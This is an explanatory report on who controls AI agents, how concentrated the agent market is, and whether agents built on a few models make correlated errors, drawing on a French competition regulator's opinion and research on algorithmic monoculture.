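# Centralised control of AI agents and the long-term health of AI ecosystems

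## What is an AI agent ecosystem, and what would make it last?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out tasks with some independence from its user. People and companies use agents to write code, answer customers, shop and arrange travel. Most agents depend on things their users never see, such as a model trained by a large company, rented computers and websites owned by others. The AI agent ecosystem consists of the companies that supply the models (providers), the services that connect users to agents and agents to other services (agent platforms), and the tools, standards, data sources, users and overseers that agents depend on. A few firms hold most of the market for models and platforms, which economists call concentration. Its effects on the ecosystem may take years to appear.

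### Goals and means

A simple chatbot asked how to rebook a cancelled flight lists the steps, and the traveller still has to take them. An agent can search for seats, sign in to the airline's site, change the ticket and pay the difference. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the user's "goal autonomy" from the agent's "solution autonomy". Only the user sets the goal, such as being in Denver by noon tomorrow. The agent chooses the flight and the order of the steps, and changes course when a seat sells out. Solution autonomy makes agents useful but also hard to predict, because an instruction leaves much unsaid. The traveller, for example, may not have said that she would pay more to avoid two changes of plane.

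In technical terms, an agent is software that runs a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Australian government, divides the loop into planning the next step, acting on it and observing the result, repeating until the task is done. It does not count software without such a loop as an agent. The model does the planning. A program called a "harness" turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back, and a "scaffold" gives the model its tools, memory and web access. Reid and colleagues use words such as "plan" as shorthand, meaning only that the software produces output we would associate with planning if it came from a person.

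Agents can be more or less independent, since a harness can hold an action until a person approves it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sells agents called dots. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a price cut on a television its owner has just bought, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the owner agrees. Such approvals keep a person involved in the decision, though Reed and colleagues warn that people may come to rubber-stamp whatever the software suggests. Fewer approvals mean more autonomy risk, which is the risk that an agent acts in ways that neither its user nor its provider intended or allowed.

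### One rebooking, layer by layer

Suppose a storm cancels an evening flight and a traveller tells her agent, "Get me to Denver by noon, for at most $200 more." OpenAI says its agents can make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The traveller's request passes through six layers, and at each one someone has some control over the agent.

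Chips and the cloud form the bottom layer. A chip maker chooses its customers but ordinarily has little say over what they run afterwards. A cloud company has more say over the agents it hosts. It provides the environment in which they run, as *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) sets out, and it can suspend an account, which stops every agent on it. But hosting an agent does not by itself let the company steer it, because the model, the tools and the application's code may all come from other parties.

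Control over the model reaches further, because a provider can change the behaviour of all the agents that run on a model at once by retraining it or changing the limits on its use. The provider can also decide who gets access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that since 20 November 2026 companies have needed OpenAI's approval to pass on direct access to its models, though an app does not need approval merely for using a model in its own features. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download and run their trained parameters, and the developer cannot change or recall a copy on someone else's machine.

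The agent product is the layer the traveller sees. Its maker writes the harness, and so decides which tools the agent has and where it must wait for approval. Users share in this control. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a system in which the user sets goals, defines what a dot may do alone and can add custom rules, and a separate check takes place before the dot acts. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the user can pause the agent at any time, and the administrator of a company's workspace can opt out of dots. However, OpenAI can stop everyone's agents, and it decides which settings the traveller can choose from.

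Her phone's operating system comes next. Its maker can decide when an app may read the screen, run in the background or open other apps, and it can preinstall its own agent. Some of this control is now moving to agent suppliers. OpenAI gives each dot its own computer, so part of the work runs off the phone, where OpenAI has the control that the operating system's maker would have had.

The agent needs tools to look up seats and pay for one, and protocols to connect to those tools. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues, 2026) traces the two best-known protocols to large AI companies. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links agents to tools and data, in November 2024. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), which links agents to one another, followed in April 2025. *Model-Native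 Computing Architecture* (2026) likens MCP to a USB port and A2A to TCP/IP, the protocols computers use to communicate over the internet. Visa, Mastercard and Stripe have added protocols for payment. Whoever maintains a protocol can change the terms on which every agent connects through it. The operator of a single tool can only refuse requests to that tool, but one refusal may be enough to stop the whole task. For example, the agent can't buy the traveller's seat if the card network declines the payment.

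The rebooking may fail at the last step, on the airline's own site. United Airlines, in *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), announced on 11 November that it would bar unauthorised personal agents from its digital platforms and from bookings through travel agencies and aggregators. It cited the danger of sharing passwords, the risk of unintended purchases, and the legal requirement that a human confirm at check-in that the bags hold no explosives or other banned items. *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* (Southern, 2026) reports that the new terms still let search engines index the airline's public pages but require AI agents to have United's written consent. United's own app still lets customers reschedule a flight in bad weather. The security reasons are serious, but the rule also lets United decide which outside software may act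 for its customers, a power a merchant can have without owning an AI model.

Reed and colleagues argue that no single party controls such a chain from end to end, and knowledge is just as scattered. A model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how others will use it, and the user may never hear of those weaknesses. (In the EU's AI Act, the "provider" can be the developer of a whole AI system, and the "deployer" is roughly the user.) But under vertical integration, one firm owns several layers, such as the cloud, the model, the operating system and the agent, so a single management holds powers that separate companies would otherwise hold against one another.

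### Three kinds of centralised control

Centralised agent control is the ability of one or a few bodies to change, steer or stop the agents that many people use. People often treat three arrangements as one when they discuss it, although the three have different causes and need different remedies.

The most familiar form of centralised control is a firm's control over its many users' agents, which comes with providing the product. A provider that updates its model can change the behaviour of millions of agents within a day, without asking any of their users. The provider usually has good reasons for the update, and users often benefit.

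A government can use laws, licences, court orders and shareholdings to gain some control over a company, and through it over its users' agents, without any official touching the software. How much control it gains depends on the country's law and on whether courts can review its orders. It also depends on how concentrated the market is, since a government can reach most agents more easily if it has to instruct three companies rather than three hundred.

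Control can also be a matter of engineering, when one coordinating system directs many agents. In the pattern Reid and colleagues call "orchestrator-delegator", a lead agent splits a task and hands the parts to others. Its control depends on how well it passes on information, as their travel booking example shows. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot sends a plain-text note to a booking agent. The note omits the departure airport, so the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class fare from the wrong city. With a form with fixed fields, the booking agent would have seen that the airport was missing and asked for it. This kind of control does not imply that any firm or state is powerful, since an orchestrator may serve one small business in a market full of competitors.

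A right to switch agents weakens a firm's control over its users but doesn't protect them from a government that can instruct every firm at once. Breaking up a large provider would not change how any orchestrator works. These forms of control can also be combined, as when a state orders a provider to alter the model that thousands of orchestrators run on.

### Five working tests

"Ecosystem" is a metaphor from biology, and it can mislead. An agent ecosystem could last while particular firms fail, as a forest lasts although individual trees die. Size and rapid growth do not show that it will last either. The five tests used here are working tests with no standing in law or science, and each measures a capacity that the ecosystem would need over decades.

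*Can users leave?* Threatening to leave is one of the few ways an ordinary user can put pressure on a company. Users lose that power under lock-in, when leaving a service is too difficult or expensive to be a real option. Agents are prone to lock-in because they improve as they accumulate a user's history. *AI agents*, a July 2026 opinion from France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, says that retained histories allow more personal service but also make switching harder. As remedies, it urges portability, which lets users take their data and settings with them, and interoperability, which lets services from different firms work together. If the ecosystem passed this test, the traveller's new agent would have her seat preferences and access to her airline accounts on its first day.

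A market is contestable if a rival can, in practice, enter, grow and take users from an established firm. The Autorité de la concurrence finds that starting an agent business is easier than training a model, because the newcomer can build on a model that somebody else has trained. Expansion is harder. The newcomer has to reach users whose phones and browsers already contain an agent, it lacks the incumbents' data, and its computing bill rises with every task its agents perform. A market could therefore have a hundred launches a year and still not be contestable. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that imposes duties on large platforms designated as gatekeepers, is one attempt to keep digital markets contestable.

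*Do failures stay local?* An ecosystem can survive constant failures if they stay small. The concern is that algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models with shared components, may produce correlated errors. Different systems would then go wrong on the same cases more often than they would by chance. Reid and colleagues observe that a company can run many agents from one specification, so that one flaw appears in all of them, which doesn't happen in a workforce of people who think for themselves. Whether agents from different providers also fail together has to be measured.

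This test concerns systemic risk in the general sense, the risk that one failure spreads through or disables a whole system. The AI Act uses the term more narrowly. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk is one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to such things as public health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). A faulty update to a widely used protocol could therefore disable agents everywhere and still fall outside the legal definition, because a protocol is not a model. A very capable model could also meet the Act's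 presumption even if hardly anyone used it and nothing yet depended on it.

*Does the ecosystem renew its inputs?* Agents use things that people produce, such as articles, product data, open-source software and the judgement of experienced workers. If agents divert the income or attention that supports this work, the supply may shrink while the agents themselves still seem to be doing well. The Autorité de la concurrence describes one way this could happen. When a purchase runs through an agent, the shop can no longer see how its customers behave, and its own service may get worse without that information. Effective competition among agents would not prevent the decline in supply and might speed it up, since each firm gains by using shared inputs that none of them has to replenish.

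Governability is the ability of people outside a system to inspect, correct and stop its agents. Outsiders need this ability because the firm in charge may be mistaken or may profit from the fault, and the person an agent harms is often not the firm's customer. Reed and colleagues, drawing on earlier legal work by Fraser and Suzor, argue that accountability makes sense only where the responsible party has both knowledge and control. An auditor who can read the logs but cannot stop any agents has only the first, and a regulator who can order a shutdown but cannot tell which agents are at fault has only the second. Governability also depends on the setting. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. A company can usually stop its own agents, but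 when the traveller's agent deals with a stranger's agent on the open web, there may be nobody who can stop both.

The tests can conflict. Open-weight models make it easier for users to leave and for entrants to grow, but they also mean that nobody can recall some agents. A single dominant provider might repair a dangerous flaw in every agent within an afternoon, which counts strongly in its favour on the last test, though a bad repair would also reach every agent.

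## How concentrated is control over agents, and why?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (Opinion 26-A-05, 2026), a study of competition among agents by the French regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence. The figure supports the common impression that a few firms control most agents, but it counts only the users of apps and websites, and firms also control agents through business contracts, cloud services and shared models.

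### The French inquiry

The authority opened its inquiry on its own initiative on 8 January 2026. It ran a public consultation from 29 January to 6 March, received about forty replies, held hearings and consulted competition authorities abroad. In June its members heard from Google, OpenAI, the online retailer Cdiscount, the travel search company Skyscanner, the broadcaster TF1, and France's data protection authority and central bank, among others. Its staff also ran a small shopping experiment with two agents.

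An opinion of this kind describes a sector and recommends changes, but it does not decide whether any firm has broken competition law. The authority did not have to prove its account of the market in court. Much of the evidence is testimony from companies with something to gain. For example, a small agent maker has reason to stress Google's advantages, and an established firm to stress how easily users can leave. The authority quotes consultation replies without naming the respondents, so readers cannot easily weigh these interests.

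It also uses "AI agent" broadly, to include assistants that only answer questions. The 84% is therefore a share of assistants and agents together, and may differ from the share of bookings, purchases and code changes that agents carry out.

### What the market shares measure

The authority took the figure from a French news report on data from Sensor Tower (2026), a company that measures the use of apps and websites. Sensor Tower calculates share from unique users across mobile apps and the web. According to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT had 46.4% at the end of May (more than 1.1 billion monthly users), Google's Gemini 27.7% (662 million) and Anthropic's Claude 10.3% (245 million). Dividing each assistant's users by its share gives about 2.4 billion, so the whole market seems to be the sum of every assistant's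 users. A person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini would then be counted twice.

Counting users gives the same weight to someone who asks one question a month and to a programmer whose agent runs all day. The ranking changes if one counts hours instead. Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek (a Chinese assistant built on open-weight models) accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026, and that Claude was not in the top three.

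Business use is probably the largest omission. A bank may run its customer service agent through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Those requests add no visitors to the provider's app or website. Anthropic is best known for its coding agent, Claude Code, and sells heavily to companies, so its share of the work that agents do may well be higher than 10.3%.

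Counting users by brand also hides the models that brands share. The search agent Perplexity draws on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon has built its shopping assistant partly on Claude. Users of both products appear in the statistics as customers of Anthropic's competitors, although a change to Claude could affect them too.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market:

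H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

When shares are measured in per cent, the index runs from almost 0 for a market of very many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight. One firm with 40% of a market adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add a total of 400.

The 84% combined share sets a lower bound on the index. When three shares have a fixed total, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are equal, so these three contribute at least 3 × 28² = 2,352. Any other firms can only add to that. The actual shares are far from equal, which pushes the index higher. Tech Digest reports that every other assistant had less than 5%, so we can also calculate an upper bound.

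| Assistant | Share of users, end of May 2026 | Points added to the index |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.4% | 2,153 |
| Gemini | 27.7% | 767 |
| Claude | 10.3% | 106 |
| All others, each below 5% | 15.6% | at most about 75 |
| Total | 100% | between 3,026 and about 3,102 |

A market split equally among 3.3 firms would have about the same index. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission call a market highly concentrated in their December 2023 merger guidelines if its index is above 1,800. Their 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500. The actual shares give an index above both thresholds, while three equal shares of 28% would give one above only the lower threshold.

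Regulators use the index mainly to screen mergers, and they define the market with some care before calculating a score. "All AI assistants in the world" is a rough definition, and a high score does not prove that a firm can raise its prices or neglect its users. A firm can also add little to the index and still have considerable control. Claude adds only 106 points, but a change Anthropic makes to it can affect some 245 million people.

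### Defaults, data and histories

All the respondents to the French consultation described access to users as crucial. Google can have Gemini preinstalled on Android phones, which more than seven in ten smartphone owners in France use. Microsoft builds its Copilot agent into Word and Excel, and Meta has put Meta AI into WhatsApp, which has about three billion users. People can start using these agents without looking for them, installing anything or changing their habits. Each company can then use the data this produces to improve its agent, and a better agent attracts more use. The Autorité de la concurrence argues that this loop can work even if a rival has the better model.

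A built-in agent also tends to have deeper access than an outside one. Microsoft publishes interfaces that let other companies' agents connect to its products, but several firms told the authority that these agents do not necessarily get the same access to documents, calendars and messages as Microsoft's own, or work as simply. The difficulty is partly technical, because a user who lets an agent read her mail must give it some of her own permissions, and engineers have not settled how to do this safely.

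Companies that don't make a phone or an office suite can buy placement for their agents in other companies' products. Perplexity has a deal with Samsung, and xAI arranged for its Grok agent to appear in Telegram's search bar. Apple could have trained its own model but chose Google's Gemini models for its new Siri. Google already controls Android, the other main phone operating system, and this agreement extends its reach.

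Proprietary data gives established firms a further advantage. A provider with many users sees what they ask, how they respond and whether they seem satisfied. Google also has long experience collecting web pages and ranking them by quality for its search engine, which helps when an agent needs current news or prices. Other firms have to buy such material. OpenAI has agreements with more than ten news publishers, and Meta reportedly pays News Corp, the owner of the *Wall Street Journal*, tens of millions of dollars a year for a licence. Small firms may be unable to afford such deals, and publishers may prefer well-known partners.

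This barrier is lower for specialised agents. A law firm's agent mostly needs the firm's own files, which the firm can give to any agent maker. That may be one reason France has several young companies offering legal agents but only one widely used general assistant, Mistral AI's.

Stored histories make it harder for established users to switch agents. Many agents keep past conversations and "projects" with standing instructions, and a person who switches may lose both. Switching is harder for a company, which must retrain staff, connect the new agent to its software and accept a temporary drop in productivity. It may also have a contract that runs for several years.

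Some providers have made switching agents easier. In March 2026 Anthropic promoted a tool that gives the user a prompt to paste into her old agent, asking it to write down what it knows about her. She then pastes the answer into Claude. Google offered a similar tool in France by early May. However, the old provider could block the transfer by instructing its agent to refuse. The method also copies the history only once, so it is of little help to someone who wants to keep using two agents and have both remember her.

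Many people use more than one agent because the basic versions are free. They can try a new agent without giving up their old one, and the authority accepts that this limits lock-in. Using several agents may grow less common if agents become the main way people reach other online services, since people would have more to set up and more to lose with each one.

### Costs, cloud partnerships and acquisitions

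Training a model is a large one-off expense. Running it (inference) costs money every time somebody uses it, whereas a social network can add a user for almost nothing. Most consumers use the free versions, so a newcomer that suddenly becomes popular has to pay for the extra usage before it earns much revenue. Google can run Gemini in its own data centres on chips it designed, while most newcomers have to rent computing capacity. Large companies also find it easier to absorb the fixed cost of complying with regulation.

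Agents are much more expensive to run than chatbots because they work in many steps. Providers measure use in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The Autorité de la concurrence cites research suggesting that agentic tasks may consume up to 1,000 times as many tokens as ordinary ones. It also cites a consultancy's estimate that a chatbot's answer cost about 4 US cents in 2023, and that using an agent for a complex task would cost $1.20 on average in 2026.

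The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calculates that the price of language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. But it notes that this does not by itself make AI cheaper to use. If tokens cost a fifth as much as before, a task that needs 1,000 times as many still costs 200 times as much.

AI companies need computing power, which leads them to form partnerships with their rivals. OpenAI has computing agreements with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, all of which sell their own agents. Anthropic has agreements with the same three companies, as well as with Nvidia and SpaceX. Microsoft also owns a stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index treats Google and Anthropic as independent competitors despite these ties.

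The large cloud companies also run online marketplaces where agent makers can choose among models. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was available on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces. Google offered Gemini 3 only on its own marketplace, and Amazon did the same with its Nova models. OpenAI's GPT-5 was available from Amazon and Microsoft but not from Google. An agent maker that has built its product around one marketplace may therefore find that the marketplace lacks a model it wants.

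Partnerships have also helped competition. OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have grown so quickly without other companies' data centres and capital. But the terms of a partnership could harm competition, for instance if a cloud company gives its own agent priority when computing power is scarce or learns a rival's plans through its investment. The contracts are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. The authority asks competition regulators to watch such investments closely.

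A company can also buy part of the ecosystem that its rivals depend on. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the best-known website for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia says that more than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to 鲍's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*.

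Nvidia benefits if open models do well, so its purchase of Hugging Face differs from a merger between two agent makers. Fortune (2026) pointed out, before Nvidia confirmed the purchase, that people who download a model need computers to run it on. Those computers usually contain Nvidia's chips, whereas OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Anthropic are developing their own chips to reduce their dependence on Nvidia. If Hugging Face flourishes, it could therefore weaken the leading model providers while strengthening Nvidia's position as a chip supplier.

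Makers of competing chips have more reason to worry, since the owner of Hugging Face could make their products harder to find or use. Nvidia promises to keep the site open to every model builder and not to make anyone use Nvidia's computing power. Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI. 鲍 adds that officials are looking at several of Nvidia's earlier deals and at whether it put improper pressure on customers. The inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit.

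### Easy to enter, hard to grow

A new agent developer can rent nearly everything it needs to launch. Amazon's marketplace lists more than 100 models and Google's more than 200, and the developer pays by use. It then adapts a model to a particular task, often by training it further on examples from one field. Adapting a model costs money, because the examples may be confidential and experts have to label them, but it costs far less than training one from scratch.

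To grow, a newcomer needs things that competitors own and do not have to rent out, such as a place on the phone's home screen, the user's history and years of data on what people search for. The rented model also becomes a weakness as the business grows, because a supplier that provides it through an API sets the price, decides when to change the model and is the only one who can repair it. That supplier often sells an agent to the same customers. Some suppliers' terms also forbid using a model's output to develop a competing model, which removes one way for the newcomer to stop depending on them.

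The newcomer can protect itself by using several suppliers, or by running an open-weight model on computers it controls. The French authority considers open-weight users less dependent, but it doubts that open-weight models will always be good enough to keep an agent competitive. These models also require more technical skill.

OpenAI and Anthropic overcame these barriers without owning a phone operating system or an office suite. OpenAI was first on the market and built a direct relationship with its users. Anthropic reached users through many channels, including the large cloud marketplaces, a coding tool, a browser extension and connections to workplace software such as Slack. But both companies train their own leading models and have raised enormous sums, so their success is weak evidence of how a newcomer that rents its model would fare.

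### The case that the market is contestable

Some economists and lawyers think that market shares are misleading in such a young industry. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a non-profit research centre, argued this to the French authority during the consultation. Its criticism focused on the assumption that AI markets will develop as search engines and social networks did, with one firm taking most of the market and keeping it.

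Social networks tend towards a single winner because each user makes the service more valuable to the others. ICLE argues that this effect is weaker in AI because people gain little when their neighbours use the same assistant. The Autorité de la concurrence largely agrees. It found no direct network effects, only indirect ones, in which a large agent improves through use and attracts more developers and advertisers.

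ICLE also doubts that data protects incumbents as much as regulators fear. Google and Meta had vast amounts of data in 2022, but OpenAI, a much smaller company, created the most popular assistant. Data sets keep growing, and developers increasingly train models on synthetic data produced by other models. AI also has so many uses that companies can specialise, and a provider that leads in coding won't necessarily lead in shopping or medicine.

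The leader's position has been unstable. According to ICLE, ChatGPT accounted for roughly 86% of global chatbot traffic between April 2024 and March 2025, and for about 65% in January 2026. If the two counts are comparable, ChatGPT's contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from about 7,400 points to 4,200. Few dominant firms in other industries have lost share so fast. ICLE concludes that investment, innovation and young firms' ability to raise money are better indicators of competition than market shares at a single moment. Even an entrant that fails may do some good by forcing the established firm to improve its product.

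Open-weight models strengthen this argument. The best of them are some months behind the leading closed models. In a July 2026 comparison, the French authority found that they came close to the main proprietary models and often surpassed those models' older versions. A provider that raises its prices too far therefore risks losing customers to models only some months behind its own, which any firm with enough computers can run. This threat is strong for routine work, such as sorting invoices, but weaker for difficult tasks, where a small difference in reliability may decide whether an agent can finish at all.

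Integration has benefits too. If separate firms make an agent and the phone it runs on, each adds its own profit margin, and the customer may pay more than a single owner would charge. A built-in agent may also work better. ICLE points to a US case in which Judge Amit Mehta refused to stop Google from favouring Gemini in its Chrome browser, because Google's competitors promote their own AI products in the same way. It warns that regulators can distort a market by acting too early or let a firm entrench itself by acting too late.

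ICLE's best example is Meta AI. Although it is built into WhatsApp, it had only about 0.2% of the market in the year to March 2025 and was still under 1% in January 2026. If default placement were decisive, Meta AI should have done much better. The example is weaker because it is unclear whether the figures include conversations inside WhatsApp, which a count of visits to chatbot websites would miss.

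The gains of other rivals are also less encouraging than they look. ChatGPT lost share mainly to Gemini and Claude, the next two largest assistants, while every other assistant stayed below 5%. Gemini has the support of Android and Google Search, which fits the French account at least as well as ICLE's. The argument from open models has another weakness. As models become more alike, users have less reason to choose an agent for its model and more reason to choose it for its connections to their mail and files. Better open models could therefore shift power from model providers to companies that own phone platforms and office software.

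### Evidence that would decide between the two views

Both sides can explain the shares of May 2026, so the test is how the shares change from here. If the market is contestable, a company outside the current three should eventually pass, say, 10% of users, and the combined share of the three should fall. If the three are entrenched, their ranking may keep changing while their combined share stays above 80%.

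Estimates of market share need better data. Regulators could require providers to report tasks completed, tokens processed and revenue, including sales through APIs and cloud marketplaces. They could then count agents by underlying model as well as by brand. It would also help to know what fraction of agent work runs on open-weight models, and whether their lag behind closed models is shrinking on long agentic tasks or only on short tests.

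Defaults are easier to study, because regulators sometimes change them. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta, as a temporary measure, to keep WhatsApp open to competing assistants. Researchers could compare how those assistants fare in Europe and in countries without such an order. A similar comparison of phones with and without a preinstalled agent would show whether people keep using the default after trying an alternative.

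Survey researchers usually ask people whether they use more than one agent, but the answer is weak evidence of whether they are locked in. It would be more useful to ask whether they changed their main agent in the past year and what they lost by switching. Companies that rent models could report how often they changed supplier after a price rise, how long the change took, and whether their product still worked as well afterwards.

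## Do agents built on a few models fail together?

Market shares show how many people use each provider's agents, but not whether those agents fail on the same cases. The usual worry about algorithmic monoculture comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin a region's harvest if every field holds the same variety. By that analogy, a shared algorithm works well in normal times and becomes dangerous only when something unexpected happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that even in normal times, a shared algorithm can lower the total quality of firms' decisions despite being more accurate than each firm's own judgement.

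### A better algorithm with worse results

Suppose two firms each want to hire one of three candidates, A, B and C, who are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. The firms don't know these values. Each firm ranks the candidates, either by its own judgement or with an algorithm available to both. A coin toss decides which firm hires first. That firm takes the top candidate on its list, and the other takes the highest-ranked candidate left on its own.

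All the rankings are prone to error. In the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings, the probability of a ranking is multiplied by a fixed factor below 1 for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. In this example, the factor is 0.5 for a firm's own judgement and 0.46 for the algorithm, so the algorithm makes slightly fewer mistakes. The ranking BCA has two wrong pairs, because A belongs above both B and C. A firm's own judgement therefore produces it a quarter as often (0.5 × 0.5) as the correct ranking. Dividing each ranking's relative frequency by the sum for all six possible rankings gives its probability.

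| Ranking | Wrong pairs | Probability, own judgement | Probability, shared algorithm | Combined value of top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 38.1% | 41.0% | 5 |
| ACB | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% | 4 |
| BAC | 1 | 19.0% | 18.8% | 5 |
| BCA | 2 | 9.5% | 8.7% | 3 |
| CAB | 2 | 9.5% | 8.7% | 4 |
| CBA | 3 | 4.8% | 4.0% | 3 |

If both firms rely on their own judgement, the one that hires first gets a candidate worth 2.429 on average. The second firm can expect 1.667 if the first hired A, 2.524 if it hired B and 2.667 if it hired C. The average for the second firm, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 2.054, so the two firms together get about 4.483.

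If both firms use the algorithm, they share the same list. The firm that hires first does better than before, averaging 2.472, because the algorithm ranks A first more often. But the other firm has to hire the second candidate on the list, who is worth exactly 2 on average. The total falls to about 4.472 because the second firm no longer ranks the candidates independently. When the algorithm produces the ranking CBA, the firms hire C and B, and neither hires A, the best candidate. A firm with its own list would have had a two-in-three chance of choosing A once C was gone.

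If both firms use the shared algorithm, a firm that goes back to its own judgement while the other keeps the algorithm lowers its average from 2.236 to 2.229. If neither uses it, a firm that adopts it raises its average from 2.241 to 2.277. Both firms therefore adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this with Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer. The two firms' total would be highest, at about 4.505, if exactly one used the algorithm.

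The loss in this example is only about 0.25%, and it occurs only when the factor is between about 0.450 and 0.468. Below that range, the algorithm is so accurate that sharing it raises the total. Above it, a firm whose competitor has adopted the algorithm does better to keep its own judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4% in another example, where the candidates' values came from a uniform distribution and the errors from a normal one.

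Their general theorem shows that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm will create this trap if two conditions hold. The first is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top name on either list is worth more on average than the second name on that list. The second is that a firm that hires second does better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other models of error do not always meet them. In the Plackett-Luce model, which builds a ranking by drawing one candidate at a time, sharing a ranking does no harm, because the second name on the list is as good as a fresh choice from the remaining candidates. The theorem shows that harm is possible, but how much occurs in practice depends on how real systems make mistakes.

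### People whom every system fails

Kleinberg and Raghavan count the cost to firms. A job applicant has a different concern, which is that every employer might reject her for the same bad reason. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share one would expect if the systems' failures were unrelated:

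H = (share of people whom all systems fail) ÷ (product of the systems' failure rates)

If two systems each fail 10% of people, we would expect both to fail the same 1% by chance. If both fail the same 3%, H is 3% divided by the expected 1%, or 3. H is measured relative to chance because inaccurate systems will fail more of the same people even if their errors are unrelated.

The researchers then tested whether shared training data raises H. Using records of 1,000 German credit contracts and US census data on 3.6 million people, they trained models to predict outcomes such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. They compared models trained on the same records with models each trained on different records from the same source. Models that shared records generally failed more people jointly, but the error rates were almost the same, so checking only each model's accuracy would not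 have revealed the difference. The effect was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares groups could miss it too.

Sharing a model gave mixed results. The researchers adapted foundation models, which are large models that developers train once and reuse for many tasks. In tests on photographs, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models adapted from a shared foundation model, contrary to the researchers' expectations. They suggest that the foundation model's much larger training set kept the adapted models from learning the quirks of one collection of photographs. In both the photograph and text experiments, joint failures were more common when they left the shared model unchanged and trained only a small final layer than when they retrained the whole model. These were benchmark experiments with small or older models, so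 they are weak evidence of how many people deployed systems lock out.

### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison, of more than 350 language models. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a public Hugging Face ranking, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from HELM, a set of tests run by Stanford. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés matched 30 job descriptions.

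Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and measured how often they gave the same wrong answer. Each HELM question has three wrong options, so models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. They matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected by chance.

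More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 7 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face questions and about 2 points more often on HELM. If this also holds for today's models, failures in a market with ten leading providers would not necessarily be much more varied than in a market with three. Reducing provider concentration may therefore do little to reduce algorithmic monoculture, although the two problems are related.

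Kim and colleagues used the résumé ratings to simulate a job market. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 multiplied by itself 20 times). With language models, around 20% got none. Part of that gap is legitimate, since all the firms used the same job description and some applicants were presumably unsuited to the job. The simulation shows that applying to more firms helps much less than it would if the firms' decisions were unrelated. Kim and colleagues also mention Peng and Garg's counterargument that about the same number of people find work under a shared algorithm, and those it ranks highly can choose among several offers. Applicants may therefore do better on average even though some are shut out.

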